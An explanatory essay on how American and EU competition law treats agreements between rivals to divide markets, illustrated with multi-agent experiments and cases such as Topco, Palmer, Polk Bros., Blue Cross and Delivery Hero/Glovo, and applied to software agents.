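A division is less risky if each agent could do the other's work when needed. Mao and Perrault tested this in two versions of Overcooked. In the first, each agent had its own half of the kitchen with everything it needed to make soup. One agent loaded onions in about 69% of its choices and also handled the later steps, while the other waited in 72% of its choices. They never handed each other anything.

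One agent was doing most of the work, although the two agents' different patterns of action could pass for a division of labour. The researchers then placed each agent in the kitchen alone. The busy one delivered 4 soups and the waiting one 2, so both could do the whole job. Together they averaged 6.8 soups. Either the waiting agent contributed more than its choices suggest, or the busy one performed worse without its partner.

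In the other version, one side of the kitchen had the ingredients and the other had the pots and serving window. The pair delivered 7.6 soups on average, but each agent alone delivered none. Because of the layout, neither agent could have learned to do the whole job by itself.

In Perolat and colleagues' walled maps, agents knew how to pick apples in a rival's region, but the rival could keep them out. Testing each agent alone on the map would not reveal this exclusion, because each would do well. The test also has to let an agent try to enter the region while the rival is there.

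For sellers, the same two checks would distinguish a firm that can't make its rival's product from one that can but doesn't. A firm that has specialized can still limit its rival's price if it can easily return to the product it dropped. If it has sold its machines or forgotten how to make the product, buyers may be left with a single seller, even if the division began innocently. Lin and colleagues' agents could add a product again in any round but stayed out, so the ability to return does not by itself protect buyers.

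### When nobody is buying

Most of these environments have no buyers and therefore no prices, so they cannot show the harm that competition law is mainly concerned with. In Overcooked, each soup earns a fixed reward, so a team can't earn more by delivering fewer soups. Sellers in a market can earn more by selling less, as the two firms in the earlier example did by dividing their products.

Both firms earn more under that division, so an analyst who compared only the agents' rewards would approve of it. When agents sell, the comparison with generalists should therefore also include the quantity, price and quality that customers get.

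Johanson and colleagues' fruit market is an exception, because its agents buy from each other. When several nearby farmers make acceptable offers, the software matches a buyer with one of the most generous. If each Banana Farmer kept to its own area, an Apple Farmer might find only one seller and have to give three apples for a banana instead of one apple. A high price in one area wouldn't prove that this had happened, since Johanson and colleagues found that prices also vary with the local supply of fruit. It would be more useful to compare that price with the price in an area where bananas are just as scarce but several farmers sell them.

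## When do American courts condemn a division outright, and when do they weigh its benefits?

Courts seldom have the data to calculate whether a division hurts buyers. American courts therefore sort agreements by type first, and they measure the effects of only some types.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody, so the courts have read the section as a ban on unreasonable restraints. Under the rule of reason, a court considers the business, the restraint, its history and its effects. Under the per se rule, some agreements are illegal without any such inquiry. An agreement between competitors to divide a market normally falls under the per se rule. If it supports a legitimate joint activity, however, it may count as an ancillary restraint, and the court then weighs its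 benefits. (Both rules require an agreement, and since the *Twombly* decision of 2007 plaintiffs have had to allege facts that plausibly suggest one.)

### The pipe makers' secret auctions

The distinction between bare and ancillary restraints dates from an 1898 case about cast-iron pipe. Chief Justice Burger summarised the facts in a 1972 Supreme Court dissent. The manufacturers controlled two-thirds of the pipe output in a region covering more than three-quarters of the United States. They reserved some cities for particular members, who sold there at a price their association set while the others submitted fictitious bids. For other orders, the members held a secret auction among themselves, and whoever offered the association the largest bonus got the sale.

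An auction like this can send each order to the cheapest producer and still hurt buyers. Suppose the association sets a price of 24 a ton, and one member can make the pipe for 16 and a second for 19. The first can offer a bonus of up to 8 and the second only 5, so the first gets the order. If the two had bid honestly for the customer's business, the first would also have won, but at just under 19. The same member makes the pipe either way, so the arrangement saves nothing on production, and the customer pays about 5 a ton more.

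The manufacturers argued that their prices were reasonable. Judge William Howard Taft rejected this defence, because the agreement gave the manufacturers, and not the market, the power to set prices. Before the Sherman Act, a court would merely have refused to enforce such a contract. The Act made it a crime and let its victims sue for damages, as the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Addyston Pipe & Steel Co* explains. (The Sixth Circuit is one of the regional federal appeals courts.)

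Taft did not want to outlaw partnerships, though, and partners usually promise not to compete with their own firm. He called such a promise "only ancillary to the main end of the union". *The Ancillary Restraints Doctrine After Dagher* quotes his requirement that an ancillary restraint be necessary to protect "the legitimate fruits of the contract". The pipe makers had no shared business for their agreement to protect, which made it what lawyers call a "naked" restraint.

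### Exclusive territories for a shared grocery brand

Topco was a cooperative of about 25 small and medium-sized supermarket chains in 33 states. It bought more than 1,000 products for them, most under brand names it owned. Each chain could sell Topco-brand goods only in its assigned territory, where in practice it was the only chain selling them. A chain could open stores in another chain's territory, but it normally needed that chain's consent to sell Topco-brand goods there.

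The cooperative defended the territories as the only way for small chains to have a label of their own. A large chain such as A&P sold its own label only in its own stores, which kept customers loyal and improved its bargaining position with national manufacturers. The small chains could not develop such a label alone, and a shared one would not set a chain apart if a nearby competitor also sold it. The trial judge agreed, finding that the lost competition in Topco goods mattered far less than the members' greater ability to compete with the large chains. Topco goods made up about 10% of members' sales, and the average member had about 6% of the market in its area.

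In 1972 the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the ruling without deciding whether the judge was right about the economics. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote for the majority that territorial divisions between competitors are illegal per se, and that courts are "of limited utility in examining difficult economic problems". He saw no meaningful way to weigh competition lost in one part of the economy against competition gained in another. He thought any such trade should be left to Congress, because private firms think too much of their own interests. Marshall also noticed that Topco contradicted itself by saying both that chains would leave if they had no exclusive territories and that the territories hardly affected where they opened stores.

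In the U.S. Supreme Court oral argument in *United States v. Topco Associates, Inc* (1971), the government's lawyer, Howard Shapiro, said that Topco could supply each chain with a separate brand, so that every chain had an exclusive label without an exclusive territory. In Michigan, two members with overlapping licences had competed throughout the area, and one of them had still increased its revenue. When a justice asked what should happen if Topco could not survive without territories, Shapiro answered that Topco would have to go.

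Even some of the justices thought the result perverse. Harry Blackmun expected the decision to help the big chains get bigger, and he voted with the majority only because the per se rule seemed too well established to oppose. Burger pointed out in his dissent that no Topco goods had existed before the chains set up the cooperative, so the members had not agreed to stop competing in an established product line. The legal scholar and judge Richard Posner wrote in 2001 that *Topco* and an earlier ruling about Sealy mattresses were "dead as dodos". *Insurers a Little Bluer as Court Finds Exclusive Service Areas*, from the law firm Taft, includes him among several critics.

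### Two bar-review companies

The Supreme Court relied on *Topco* again in *Palmer v. BRG of Georgia, Inc* (1990), a case about courses that prepare law graduates for the bar exam. The largest national provider, HBJ, entered Georgia in 1976. From 1977 to 1979 it competed hard with BRG, the other main provider there. In 1980 HBJ agreed to leave Georgia and gave BRG an exclusive licence to use its materials and trade name in the state. BRG agreed not to compete with HBJ elsewhere. BRG's price immediately rose from $150 to over $400.

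HBJ received $100 for each student BRG enrolled and 40% of revenue over $350, so it had a stake in the higher price. If the threshold applied to each student's fee, a fee of $400 would bring HBJ $120 and leave BRG $280. At the old fee of $150, BRG would have kept only $50.

Two lower courts had found the agreement lawful. The appeals court thought that price fixing required an explicit agreement on prices, and that market allocation required the firms to split a market in which they had both competed. The Supreme Court rejected both requirements. It held that agreements to divide markets are unlawful whether firms split a market they both serve or each keeps a separate market for itself. The Court added that the members in *Topco* had never competed in the same market.

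Under this part of the ruling, firms that agreed to keep their agents in separate territories can't defend the agreement by showing that the agents had never competed. The agreement may still have removed a potential competitor, meaning a firm that could realistically have entered.

BRG and HBJ had something like a joint activity, because BRG licensed HBJ's materials. The Court gave this no weight. The licence added no new provider in Georgia, where HBJ was already selling its own course, and HBJ could have licensed its materials without promising to leave. Justice Marshall dissented, but only because the Court had decided the case without giving the parties a full hearing.

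### Two stores in one building

Polk Bros. sold appliances and home furnishings, while Forest City sold building materials, lumber and tools. In 1972 they began to discuss sharing a site in Burbank, Illinois. Polk put up one building with a separate store for each firm, and the stores shared a car park. Before moving in, the firms divided their products. Forest City promised not to sell major appliances or furniture there, and Polk promised not to sell building materials, tools, paint and various other lines. They also listed products that both could sell.

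The arrangement lasted until new managers at Forest City began to worry about falling profits. Two of the firm's three stores near Chicago sold large appliances, but the one in Burbank could not, which made it uneconomical to advertise the appliances. In January 1983 Forest City told Polk that it considered the promises invalid, and Polk sued. Forest City started selling appliances at Burbank while the case was pending. The trial court held that the promises were illegal per se.

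On a sales record, this division would look much like the one between the two selling agents, because each firm kept to its own products. The Seventh Circuit's *Polk Bros., Inc. v. Forest City Enterprises, Inc* (1985) distinguishes such cases by what else the firms did. A restraint is naked if it comes with no new production or products, and ancillary if it helps a larger joint project succeed. Here the firms had built a place where shoppers could find nearly everything needed to furnish and maintain a home. The appeals court therefore applied the rule of reason, according to LexPlug's summary, *Polk Bros., Inc. v. Forest City Enterprises, Inc*.

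The promises protected the project from free riding, where one firm benefits from what another pays for. Suppose Polk charges $500 for a refrigerator and spends $40 of that on staff who demonstrate it. If Forest City sold the same model next door for $470 without such staff, customers could see the demonstration at Polk and buy from Forest City. Polk would then have good reason to cut its staff, or to refuse to share a site in the first place.

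The restraint was also narrow, applying to a single site, and Forest City already sold appliances at other stores nearby. The Seventh Circuit reasoned that an agreement is unlikely to harm consumers unless the firms can raise prices by reducing output. Two stores in a large metropolitan area would find that difficult if shoppers could easily go elsewhere. A court would need to look more closely at the same promises between the only two stores in an isolated town.

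### A van line and its agents

Robert Bork (1986), by then a judge, applied the same approach to a moving company in *Rothery Storage & Van Co. v. Atlas Van Lines, Inc.* His use of "consumer welfare" had caused the confusion described earlier. Atlas had 490 local movers as its agents. It booked and dispatched long-distance jobs, trained drivers, advertised nationally and insured the shipments, while the agents packed and drove.

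After deregulation began in 1979, the agents could easily get permission to carry goods between states for themselves. They could use Atlas's reputation, equipment and training for these jobs without paying Atlas. In 1982 Atlas told them to either stop taking interstate jobs of their own or move that business to a separate company with a different name and no access to Atlas's facilities. Several agents sued, calling this an illegal boycott.

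Bork accepted that the policy was an agreement between competitors, but upheld it for two reasons. First, Atlas and its agents had at most 6% of the market. If they cut their output to raise prices, other firms would take over the jobs. The market's concentration index was about 0.05, half the level at which the government then considered a market moderately concentrated. Second, the policy stopped agents from using services that Atlas paid for to compete against it. Without the policy, Atlas would have had less reason to provide those services.

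Bork also said that later Supreme Court decisions had "effectively overruled" *Topco* as a rule against all agreements of this kind. One was *Broadcast Music, Inc. v. Columbia Broadcasting System, Inc.* (White, 1979), about a licence that let broadcasters play any song in a collection of up to three million. Thousands of composers sold the licence jointly at a single price, which was literally price fixing. But no composer could have offered it alone, and selling every song separately would have been very expensive. The composers could also still license their songs individually.

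Bork's conclusion went further than the Supreme Court has. Only the Supreme Court can overrule its decisions, and it cited *Topco* with approval in *Palmer*, four years after Bork's opinion. But *Palmer* did not involve a venture like Topco's, so it doesn't settle how the Court would treat a shared brand today.

Judge Patricia Wald agreed with the outcome in the Atlas case but not with all of Bork's reasoning. She objected to the suggestion that a small market share could decide the case without any weighing of harm and benefit. She wrote that the Supreme Court had not decided rule-of-reason cases that way, and that the law might have purposes beyond preventing higher prices and lower output.

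The rule of reason doesn't guarantee approval either. American universities have to cooperate to stage football games, so in 1984 the Supreme Court applied the rule to their shared plan for selling television rights. The universities lost because the plan limited how many games could appear on television and they could not show that this made anything more efficient.

### How necessary must the restraint be?

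Judges have not settled on one test of necessity. Bork required only that a restraint be subordinate to a separate, legitimate transaction and make it work better, and he did not think courts should try to measure degrees of necessity. But any part of a restraint that suppresses competition without making the venture more efficient is not ancillary. In Atlas's case, a rule against using its trucks for private jobs would easily pass, but a rule against agents owning unrelated local businesses would have little to do with the free riding.

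The Seventh Circuit also looks at whether an agreement promoted productivity when the firms adopted it. A firm may train a salesman and share its customer list only because he has promised not to compete later. When he leaves, only the restraint is still visible. If courts looked only at that moment, they would miss the reason for the promise, and firms would become less willing to train people.

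The same reasoning makes a late agreement suspicious. Two record companies formed a venture to release an album by the Three Tenors, and later agreed to temporarily stop discounting and advertising their earlier Three Tenors albums. The FTC found that this restraint was not ancillary, because it covered products outside the venture and came after the companies had formed it. The article on the case in Antitrust magazine (2004) argues that the FTC took too narrow a view, and treats the restraint as a carefully limited promise between partners. The venture may well have faced a free-riding problem, since the earlier albums could have benefited from the new album's advertising. But the agreement came too late to have persuaded the companies to form the venture.

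It is also unclear how much firms must prove, and when. In 2023 the Seventh Circuit revived a lawsuit over a clause that stopped McDonald's restaurants from hiring each other's workers. The trial court had accepted that the clause was ancillary to the franchise contracts. The U.S. Department of Justice (2022) and the FTC argued that the trial court had misapplied the doctrine, and the appeals court held that McDonald's would have to support this defence with evidence. Sweat, in *Deslandes v. McDonald's*, argues that the decision directly contradicts *Polk Bros.* and adds to the uncertainty. *Polk Bros.* does set a low threshold, requiring courts to apply the rule of reason if an agreement "arguably" promoted productivity.

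A fixed label can also mislead in the other direction. In *Major League Baseball Properties, Inc. v. Salvino, Inc.*, baseball clubs licensed their logos through one company. Sotomayor agreed that the clubs should win, but criticised her colleagues for taking an overly formalistic view of what counts as price fixing. She preferred to ask whether the restraint was ancillary to the clubs' venture.

### Exclusive areas for health insurers

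A long dispute over American health insurance shows how whether a court condemns a division outright can depend on firms dropping one of several restraints. The Blue Cross and Blue Shield Association belongs to 36 independent insurers, and each has an exclusive area where it can use the Blue Cross and Blue Shield names. An insurer could do business elsewhere under another name, but the association limited how much. Business under the Blue names had to provide at least 80% of an insurer's health revenue within its area and at least two-thirds of its health insurance revenue nationally. An insurer with $8 billion a year in Blue health insurance revenue could therefore earn at most $4 billion from other brands nationwide.

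In April 2018 a federal court in Alabama held that the exclusive areas and revenue limits together were illegal per se, according to the law firm Taft. The insurers controlled the association that set the rules, much as the supermarket chains controlled Topco. Unlike Topco's territories, the revenue limits also directly reduced competition outside the shared brand. The insurers argued that they needed the areas to create a new product, but the court disagreed because other companies sold health insurance without dividing the country.

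The court did not condemn everything the insurers did together. Under one programme, each insurer let the others' members use the discounts it had negotiated with local doctors and hospitals. The court treated this as joint purchasing, which could have benefits, so it applied the rule of reason. It also applied that standard to a rule protecting the shared names. A division inside a joint venture may therefore be illegal while the rest of the venture survives.

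The insurers later agreed to drop the national revenue limit as part of a settlement with their subscribers. In August 2022 the same court ruled that, without that limit, the rule of reason should apply to the exclusive territories. The insurers had kept the territories for the shared names, but they could now compete as much as they liked nationally under other names. Anyone challenging the territories would have to show harm to competition in a particular market, though a court could still find them unlawful.

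### When all the agents work for one firm

None of these rules applies to the two warehouse agents from the first example. In *Copperweld* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a company and its wholly owned subsidiary could not conspire with each other under Section 1. Bork described the principle broadly, saying that the section does not cover agreements within a single enterprise. The Seventh Circuit gave the example of a chain of stores, whose managers could set prices independently and compete with each other but are not legally required to.

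A firm may therefore assign one of its agents to the first aisle and another to the second. It may also give each agent a different product or sales territory, even if competition between them would lower prices for buyers. Section 1 doesn't apply, because a firm doesn't have to compete with itself. The firm could still break other rules, such as the ban on monopolization, which applies to single firms.

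Rival firms can't claim this protection merely by acting through a common body. Atlas tried to claim it by arguing that its board of directors had adopted the disputed policy, but Bork rejected the argument because most of the directors represented companies that competed with Atlas or could do so. The National Football League's teams made a similar argument about the company that licensed their logos, and a unanimous Supreme Court rejected it in *American Needle* (2010). Stevens wrote that the teams' shared interest in a successful league justified many joint decisions, but that those decisions were still agreements between separate businesses.

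By the same reasoning, two competing firms would remain separate if they bought agents from the same software company or let a single shared agent set their prices, because each would still keep its own profits and have its own reasons to compete. However, a court would need evidence that the firms had made an agreement.

### Federal guidance since 2024

Firms that want to share a depot or a brand with a competitor can't find the current approach of the Department of Justice and the FTC in one document. From 2000, the agencies had guidelines that explained how they weighed the harms of collaboration between competitors against its efficiencies, with "safety zones" for some collaborations, according to the law firm Wiley's *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance* (2026). The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 without replacing them, saying they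 no longer gave reliable guidance for modern markets.

In February 2026, under new leadership, the agencies opened a public inquiry into possible replacements. The FTC asked for comments by 24 April and listed algorithmic pricing and data sharing among the possible topics. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that the withdrawal had left millions of businesses without guidance. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reported that the agencies were still working on an update in July, and no draft seems to have appeared since. In November the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether competing AI companies could lawfully agree to slow the release of new capabilities for safety reasons, or whether they needed clearer guidance first.

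The withdrawal of the guidelines did not change the Sherman Act or the court decisions. It mainly affects arrangements under the rule of reason, where firms have to predict how an agency would weigh the evidence. The guidelines never offered a safety zone for naked market allocation.

### Applying the cases to agents

The cases suggest that a court first needs to know whether the agents serve separate firms that agreed to the division. If so, it asks what the firms produce together that they could not produce as well alone, and how the division helps them do it. It then compares the scope of the division with that of the joint activity. Market shares, prices and output become important only after that.

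Suppose two delivery firms build a shared depot on the border between two districts. They might divide the work of their agents in several ways:

| Arrangement | Probable treatment under Section 1 |
|---|---|
| One of the firms assigns each of its own agents a district | Not covered, because only one firm is involved |
| The two firms agree that each will serve one district, and share nothing | Illegal per se |
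| They share the depot, and each delivers from it to only one district so that both will invest in it | Rule of reason, if the restriction plausibly helps the depot succeed |
| They share the depot, but neither may serve the other's district even from its other depots | The wider ban risks per se treatment because it reaches beyond the depot |

The legal treatment of the third arrangement is less certain than the table may suggest. The Supreme Court condemned Topco's territories even though they applied only to a shared brand, and a lower court could decide it must follow that ruling. The firms would have a better defence if customers in each district could also choose from several other delivery companies.

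These categories apply whether a person or a program carries out the deliveries. But software can make it harder to show why a restriction exists. If two firms' agents worked out a division while running the depot, a court might find no record of anyone asking whether the depot needed it. Minutes or instructions from the time would be better evidence than an efficiency argument the firms' lawyers first raised after the lawsuit began.

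### Does the per se rule catch efficient divisions?

Critics object that a court may ban an arrangement that does more good than harm. In the earlier two-product example, a division raises total surplus by 78 per product when the two makers' costs differ by 20, but a naked agreement to divide would still be illegal per se. Blackmun and Burger made a related complaint about Topco, where they thought even shoppers would lose from the ban.

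Defenders of the rule reply that courts also make mistakes when they try to pick out the good agreements. Justice Hugo Black wrote in 1958 that per se rules avoid an "incredibly complicated and prolonged economic investigation", which often proves fruitless. At the U.S. Supreme Court, Shapiro pointed out that judging Topco properly would have meant studying some 65 local markets. He accepted that the rule might occasionally condemn a harmless division, but thought predictability mattered more. Any competition lawyer could tell a supermarket chain not to divide territories with its competitors, whereas under the rule of reason the chain would have to wait for a trial to find out whether it had broken the law.

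Whether the reply succeeds depends on how common efficient divisions are, how much harm the others do and how accurately courts can tell them apart. Suppose one naked division in five has a cost gap of 20 and raises total surplus by 78, while the other four have no cost gap and each lower total surplus by 500. Averaged over all cases, a court that judged 90% of each kind correctly would gain about 14 per case from the good divisions it allowed and lose 40 per case from the bad ones it allowed by mistake. Banning all naked divisions would be better unless the court judged more than 96% of each kind correctly.

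The result can change when the divisions are less harmful. If the other four had a cost gap of 10 and each lowered total surplus by only 89, a court that was right more than 82% of the time would do better than a ban. This calculation leaves out the cost of trials and the harmful agreements firms might attempt if they had a chance of persuading a judge. It also counts only total surplus. Buyers lose at every one of these cost gaps, so a court that cared only about buyers would have no reason to look for exceptions.

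The reply is much weaker for divisions that support a real joint activity. These divisions can benefit buyers, and a judge doesn't need to estimate costs and demand to see that two firms have built a store together. Checking for an ancillary purpose is easier than measuring total surplus, and it spares some useful arrangements from the per se rule. But the check also gives firms a reason to add a token joint activity to an agreement whose real purpose is to end competition. BRG and HBJ had a genuine licence, but students in Georgia still paid more than twice as much as before.

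## What does European law require of a lawful specialisation agreement?

Firms in the European Union that want to divide work with a rival can first check the arrangement against a published list of conditions, while American firms have to predict how a court will classify it. Article 101(1) of the EU treaty prohibits agreements between firms that have the object or effect of restricting competition. Article 101(3) makes an exception for agreements that meet four conditions. Proving those conditions takes a lot of evidence, so the European Commission has exempted some common types of agreement in advance, which lawyers call a safe harbour.

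*Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/1067* (2023) creates a block exemption for specialisation agreements and applies until June 2035. It allows rivals to divide up production but not customers.

### Three kinds of agreement

In unilateral specialisation, one firm stops making a product, or agrees not to start, and buys it from a rival that agrees to supply it. In reciprocal specialisation, two firms each give up a different product and buy it from the other. In joint production, firms make a product together, for example in a factory they both own.

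For the first two kinds, the firms must already be active on the same product market, though they may sell in different countries. They don't have to close any factories, and a firm can give up all or part of its production. Joint production is also open to firms that want to enter a market together.

The firms' combined share must not exceed 20% of any market concerned, measured by the value of the previous year's sales. If their share later rises above 20%, the exemption lasts for two more calendar years. If they use the product to make something else that they sell, such as bread from dough, the 20% limit applies to the market for that second product too.

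Whatever the firms' market share, an agreement loses the exemption if it fixes the prices they charge others, limits output or sales, or allocates markets or customers. There are a few exceptions. For instance, the firms may agree how much each will make for the other, and firms that sell jointly may set a joint price. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101 of the Treaty* (2023), a single forbidden term removes the exemption for the whole agreement.

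### Two bakeries

Suppose two bakeries, Alder and Birch, sell bread and croissants to shops on both sides of a border between two EU member states. The border matters because Article 101 covers only agreements that may affect trade between member states. Alder can bake a loaf for €1.20 and a croissant for €0.80. Birch's costs are €1.50 and €0.60. Together they have 17% of bread sales and 16% of croissant sales.

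They agree that Alder will bake all the loaves and Birch all the croissants. Birch will supply croissants to Alder at 65 cents, and Alder will supply loaves to Birch at €1.25. Alder saves 15 cents on each croissant and Birch saves 25 cents on each loaf. Each also earns 5 cents on every item it bakes for the other. Each still sells both products to any shop, at whatever price it chooses. This reciprocal specialisation agreement meets the conditions for exemption.

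If one term changed, so that Alder sold only in one country and Birch only in the other, the bakeries would be allocating markets. They would lose the exemption for the entire agreement, including the exchange of loaves and croissants, even though the baking would be just as efficient and the market shares the same. An investigator could tell the two versions apart only by looking at who sells to whom.

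Other changes to the original agreement would also take it out of the safe harbour:

| Change | Why the exemption no longer applies |
|---|---|
| Each bakery drops one product, with no duty to supply or buy | The regulation doesn't count this as a specialisation agreement |
| The bakeries agree on what to charge shops | They are fixing prices |
| Their combined share of croissant sales is 26% | They are over the 20% limit, though the agreement may still be lawful |

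Birch may promise not to supply croissants to any other competing bakery. That could hurt a small bakery that wanted to buy from Birch, but the 20% limit makes it more likely that other suppliers exist. The limit gives less protection if many rivals pair up. Ten bakeries with 10% each could form five pairs, all within the limit, and every bakery would then depend on a competitor. The Commission can withdraw the exemption where competition is weak, for example because of parallel agreements like these.

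### Why each firm must be able to sell what it no longer makes

The regulation requires supply and purchase duties so that specialisation brings benefits "without one party leaving the market downstream of production entirely". Shops can therefore still buy croissants from either bakery after Alder stops baking them. By contrast, each product that one of Lin and colleagues' agents abandoned in dividing two products lost a seller.

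How much this helps buyers depends on the supply price. In the earlier two-product example, each firm could make one product for 40 and the other for 50. Suppose each now makes only its cheaper product and supplies the other firm at an agreed price, and both firms choose how much of each product to sell. For one product, the results are:

| Supply price | Units sold by the maker | Units sold by the other firm | Price to buyers | Consumer surplus | Combined profit |
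|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 40 | 60 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 50 | 46.7 | 26.7 | 63.3 | 1,344 | 1,711 |
| 60 | 53.3 | 13.3 | 66.7 | 1,111 | 1,778 |
| 70 | 60 | 0 | 70 | 900 | 1,800 |

Without any agreement, the price was 63.3 and consumer surplus was 1,344. Supply at 40 leaves buyers 256 better off. At 50, buyers are as well off as they were without the agreement, and the firms keep the whole saving. At 70, the second firm can't sell at a profit, so the outcome is the same as if the firms had simply divided the products.

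The firms earn most at 70, and the regulation doesn't set the supply price. Alder and Birch couldn't gain much from a high supply price, because other bakeries have more than 80% of sales and shops could switch to them. Two firms with the whole market would face no such pressure, which is a good reason to exclude them from the safe harbour. The European Commission warns of a similar problem with joint ventures, which can raise prices for customers by charging their owners too much.

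The supply price also helps show what an agreement is for. A firm that promises to pay 60 for something it could make for 50 is not saving on production, so it must gain some other way, in this example from buyers.

Even if the supply price is low, the bakeries may find it easier to settle on similar prices without competing once they have most of their production costs in common. The Commission's guidelines treat this as a concern mainly when the firms have market power. The bakeries need to place orders with each other, but they can do so without revealing what they charge shops.

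### Dividing territory without dividing customers

Mobile phone companies sometimes split a country when they share a network. One might install and run the equipment in the west and the other in the east, while both sell to customers everywhere. This resembles the warehouse agents' split by aisle, except that the two companies are rivals.

The Commission's guidelines don't treat these agreements as harmful by nature, unless they serve as a tool for a cartel. But each one must be assessed individually, because it can still weaken competition. For example, the company that runs the western network might refuse an upgrade its rival wants there, or charge more for it than it costs.

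At a minimum, the Commission expects each company to remain free to expand the network on its own, set its own prices and decide independently how to use radio frequencies. The companies should also exchange only the sensitive information that sharing the network requires. A territorial split is therefore easier to defend if neither company can use its half to restrict the other.

### Four conditions outside the safe harbour

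An agreement outside the safe harbour is not automatically illegal. An authority first has to show that it restricts competition. Some agreements, including those that share markets, are so likely to do harm that the authority doesn't have to prove any actual effects. Lawyers call these restrictions "by object". (European law also accepts ancillary restraints, but only if the joint activity would be impossible without them.)

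The firms can then defend the agreement under Article 101(3). They have to prove all four of these conditions:

1. The agreement produces efficiency gains, such as lower costs or better products.
2. Consumers receive a fair share of the gains, enough to at least compensate them for the lost competition.
3. Every restriction is indispensable to achieving the gains.
4. The agreement does not let the firms eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products.

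Restrictions by object resemble the agreements that American courts condemn per se. However, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 81(3) of the Treaty* (2004), which use the article's old number, explain that firms may invoke the exception even for these restrictions. Firms that divide markets have limited scope to use it, because under the 2023 guidelines, cost savings that result from market allocation are not enough to meet the conditions.

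The two-product example helps explain why such a defence would be difficult. With a cost gap of 20, a division raises total surplus by 78 but leaves buyers 211 worse off, so it fails the second condition. With a gap of 10, the firms could promise to keep charging 63.3, which would leave buyers no worse off. But each firm would then be the only seller of its product, so the division would fail the fourth condition.

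The division would probably also fail the third condition. It saves 267 by moving production to the cheaper maker, and a supply agreement could save the same amount without removing a seller. Firms that want to defend a division of sales therefore need to explain why they couldn't divide production alone.

One possible answer is that keeping a second seller is expensive. Suppose each firm must run a separate sales office for each product it sells. If the firms supplied each other at cost, closing the second office would raise total surplus only if an office cost more than 500 a period. Buyers would still lose 700 when it closed. Someone who favours a total welfare standard could reasonably object that European law blocks a real saving here. But the law requires that consumers receive a fair share of the gains, which rules out gains that go only to the firms.

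### Delivery Hero and Glovo

In June 2025 the Commission fined two food delivery companies, Germany's Delivery Hero and Spain's Glovo, €329 million for a cartel that included dividing countries between them. Delivery Hero's share was about €223 million and Glovo's about €106 million, according to *Antitrust risk of no-poach arrangements and minority shareholdings*, an article by the law firm Elvinger Hoss.

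The European Commission's *Summary of Commission Decision of 2 June 2025* (2025) describes conduct that widened over four years. In July 2018 Delivery Hero bought a minority stake in Glovo, and the companies agreed not to hire some of each other's employees. From September they also exchanged confidential information about prices, costs and strategy. These exchanges became much less frequent during 2019, notably because the companies disagreed about where each should expand.

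From January 2020 they shared markets across the European Economic Area, which consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. They did so in three ways:

- Each stayed out of countries where the other was already present.
- They coordinated who would enter countries where neither was present.
- They removed existing overlaps by buying and selling businesses. Delivery Hero sold its operations in Bulgaria, Croatia and Romania to Glovo in 2021, as Elvinger Hoss report.

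Delivery Hero's stake in Glovo grew from 15% to 37.4% before it took control, according to the law firm Hengeler Mueller's article *From Food Delivery under Full Scrutiny*. The Commission accepts that owning part of a competitor is not illegal in itself, but found that the companies used the relationship to coordinate. Delivery Hero's seat on Glovo's board let it follow Glovo's plans and influence where Glovo operated. An article on Mondaq adds that Delivery Hero threatened to use its approval rights over strategic decisions and persuaded other Glovo shareholders to support its plan to divide markets.

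The stake could also have weakened competition without any threats. If Glovo took €10 of profit from Delivery Hero, a 37.4% stake would have made €3.74 of it Delivery Hero's share, so Delivery Hero had less to gain from competing with Glovo.

This division would fall outside the safe harbour at any market share, because each company gave up selling in certain countries without arranging to keep selling there using the other's services. The regulation also covers only the preparation of services, such as running a platform, unless the firms provide the services to customers jointly. Two delivery companies could rely on it to build an ordering system together, but not to divide districts between their couriers.

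The division would also have trouble with the defence in Article 101(3), which requires all four of its conditions to be met. Delivery companies may save money by leaving a country, but savings from market allocation don't count, and diners in that country have one fewer company to choose from. The division also wasn't indispensable to the investment in Glovo, since an investor can own shares in a company without agreeing where each will operate. Greenberg Traurig's *European Commission Fines Delivery Hero and Glovo €329 Million* quotes the decision, which rejected protecting that investment as a justification. It is less clear whether the companies could have eliminated competition, because that depends on which other delivery services were active in each country.

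The companies might have had innocent reasons for some of these moves. According to Norton Rose Fulbright, the Commission observed that companies in a young market often try to become the leader and leave if they can't. A company might therefore sell a struggling business to the local leader without intending to divide markets. The stronger evidence of market division is that the two companies discussed who would enter which countries.

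The decision gives little evidence of how much diners lost. The Commission treated the division as a restriction by object, so it didn't have to measure prices. Both companies also settled, and Hengeler Mueller point out that the decision describes the market sharing in a single numbered paragraph.

The infringement ended in July 2022, when Delivery Hero took control of Glovo and the two became one business for the purposes of Article 101. Delivery Hero could then decide which of its companies served each country, much as a firm can assign its agents to different aisles, but the takeover didn't restore competition for diners. The Commission was concerned that market allocation could create "hidden market consolidation", giving firms some of the effects of a merger before they merge.

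### What if a competitor could enter in days?

In countries where only one of the two companies was active, the other was at most a potential competitor. Under the 2004 guidelines, firms from different member states restrict potential competition when they promise not to sell in each other's home markets.

The regulation defines a potential competitor as a firm that, without the agreement, would be likely to make the investments needed to enter the market within three years. That likelihood must rest on realistic grounds, not just a theoretical possibility. The Commission's 2023 guidelines suggest looking at whether the firm intends and is able to enter, what preparations it has made, and whether firms already in the market see it as a threat.

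The three-year limit is sensible when entering a market means building a factory, but a software agent might list a product in a new country within days. When entry is this fast, the limit does little to separate likely entrants from unlikely ones, and the analysis depends mostly on whether entry would be profitable. Suppose an agent could open for business in any of 200 towns but would make a profit in only 30. If nothing else would draw its firm to the other 170, the firm is a potential competitor only in those 30.

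An analyst should also assess the whole firm as the competitor, including its money, staff and licences, because there are things its agent can't do quickly. A delivery app can launch in a new city overnight, but the company still needs couriers and restaurants there. A firm doesn't stop being a potential competitor just because it limited its agent to certain markets, if it would have allowed more without the agreement.

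Some of the usual evidence is less informative when a firm relies on software, because it may need no visible preparation, whereas a firm that plans to build a factory leaves permits and loan applications. Its agent's profit forecasts and its record of entering similar markets would be better evidence. The rival's records could also include a plan to watch for the firm's arrival, which would show that the rival saw the firm as a threat. That perception is relevant under the guidelines.

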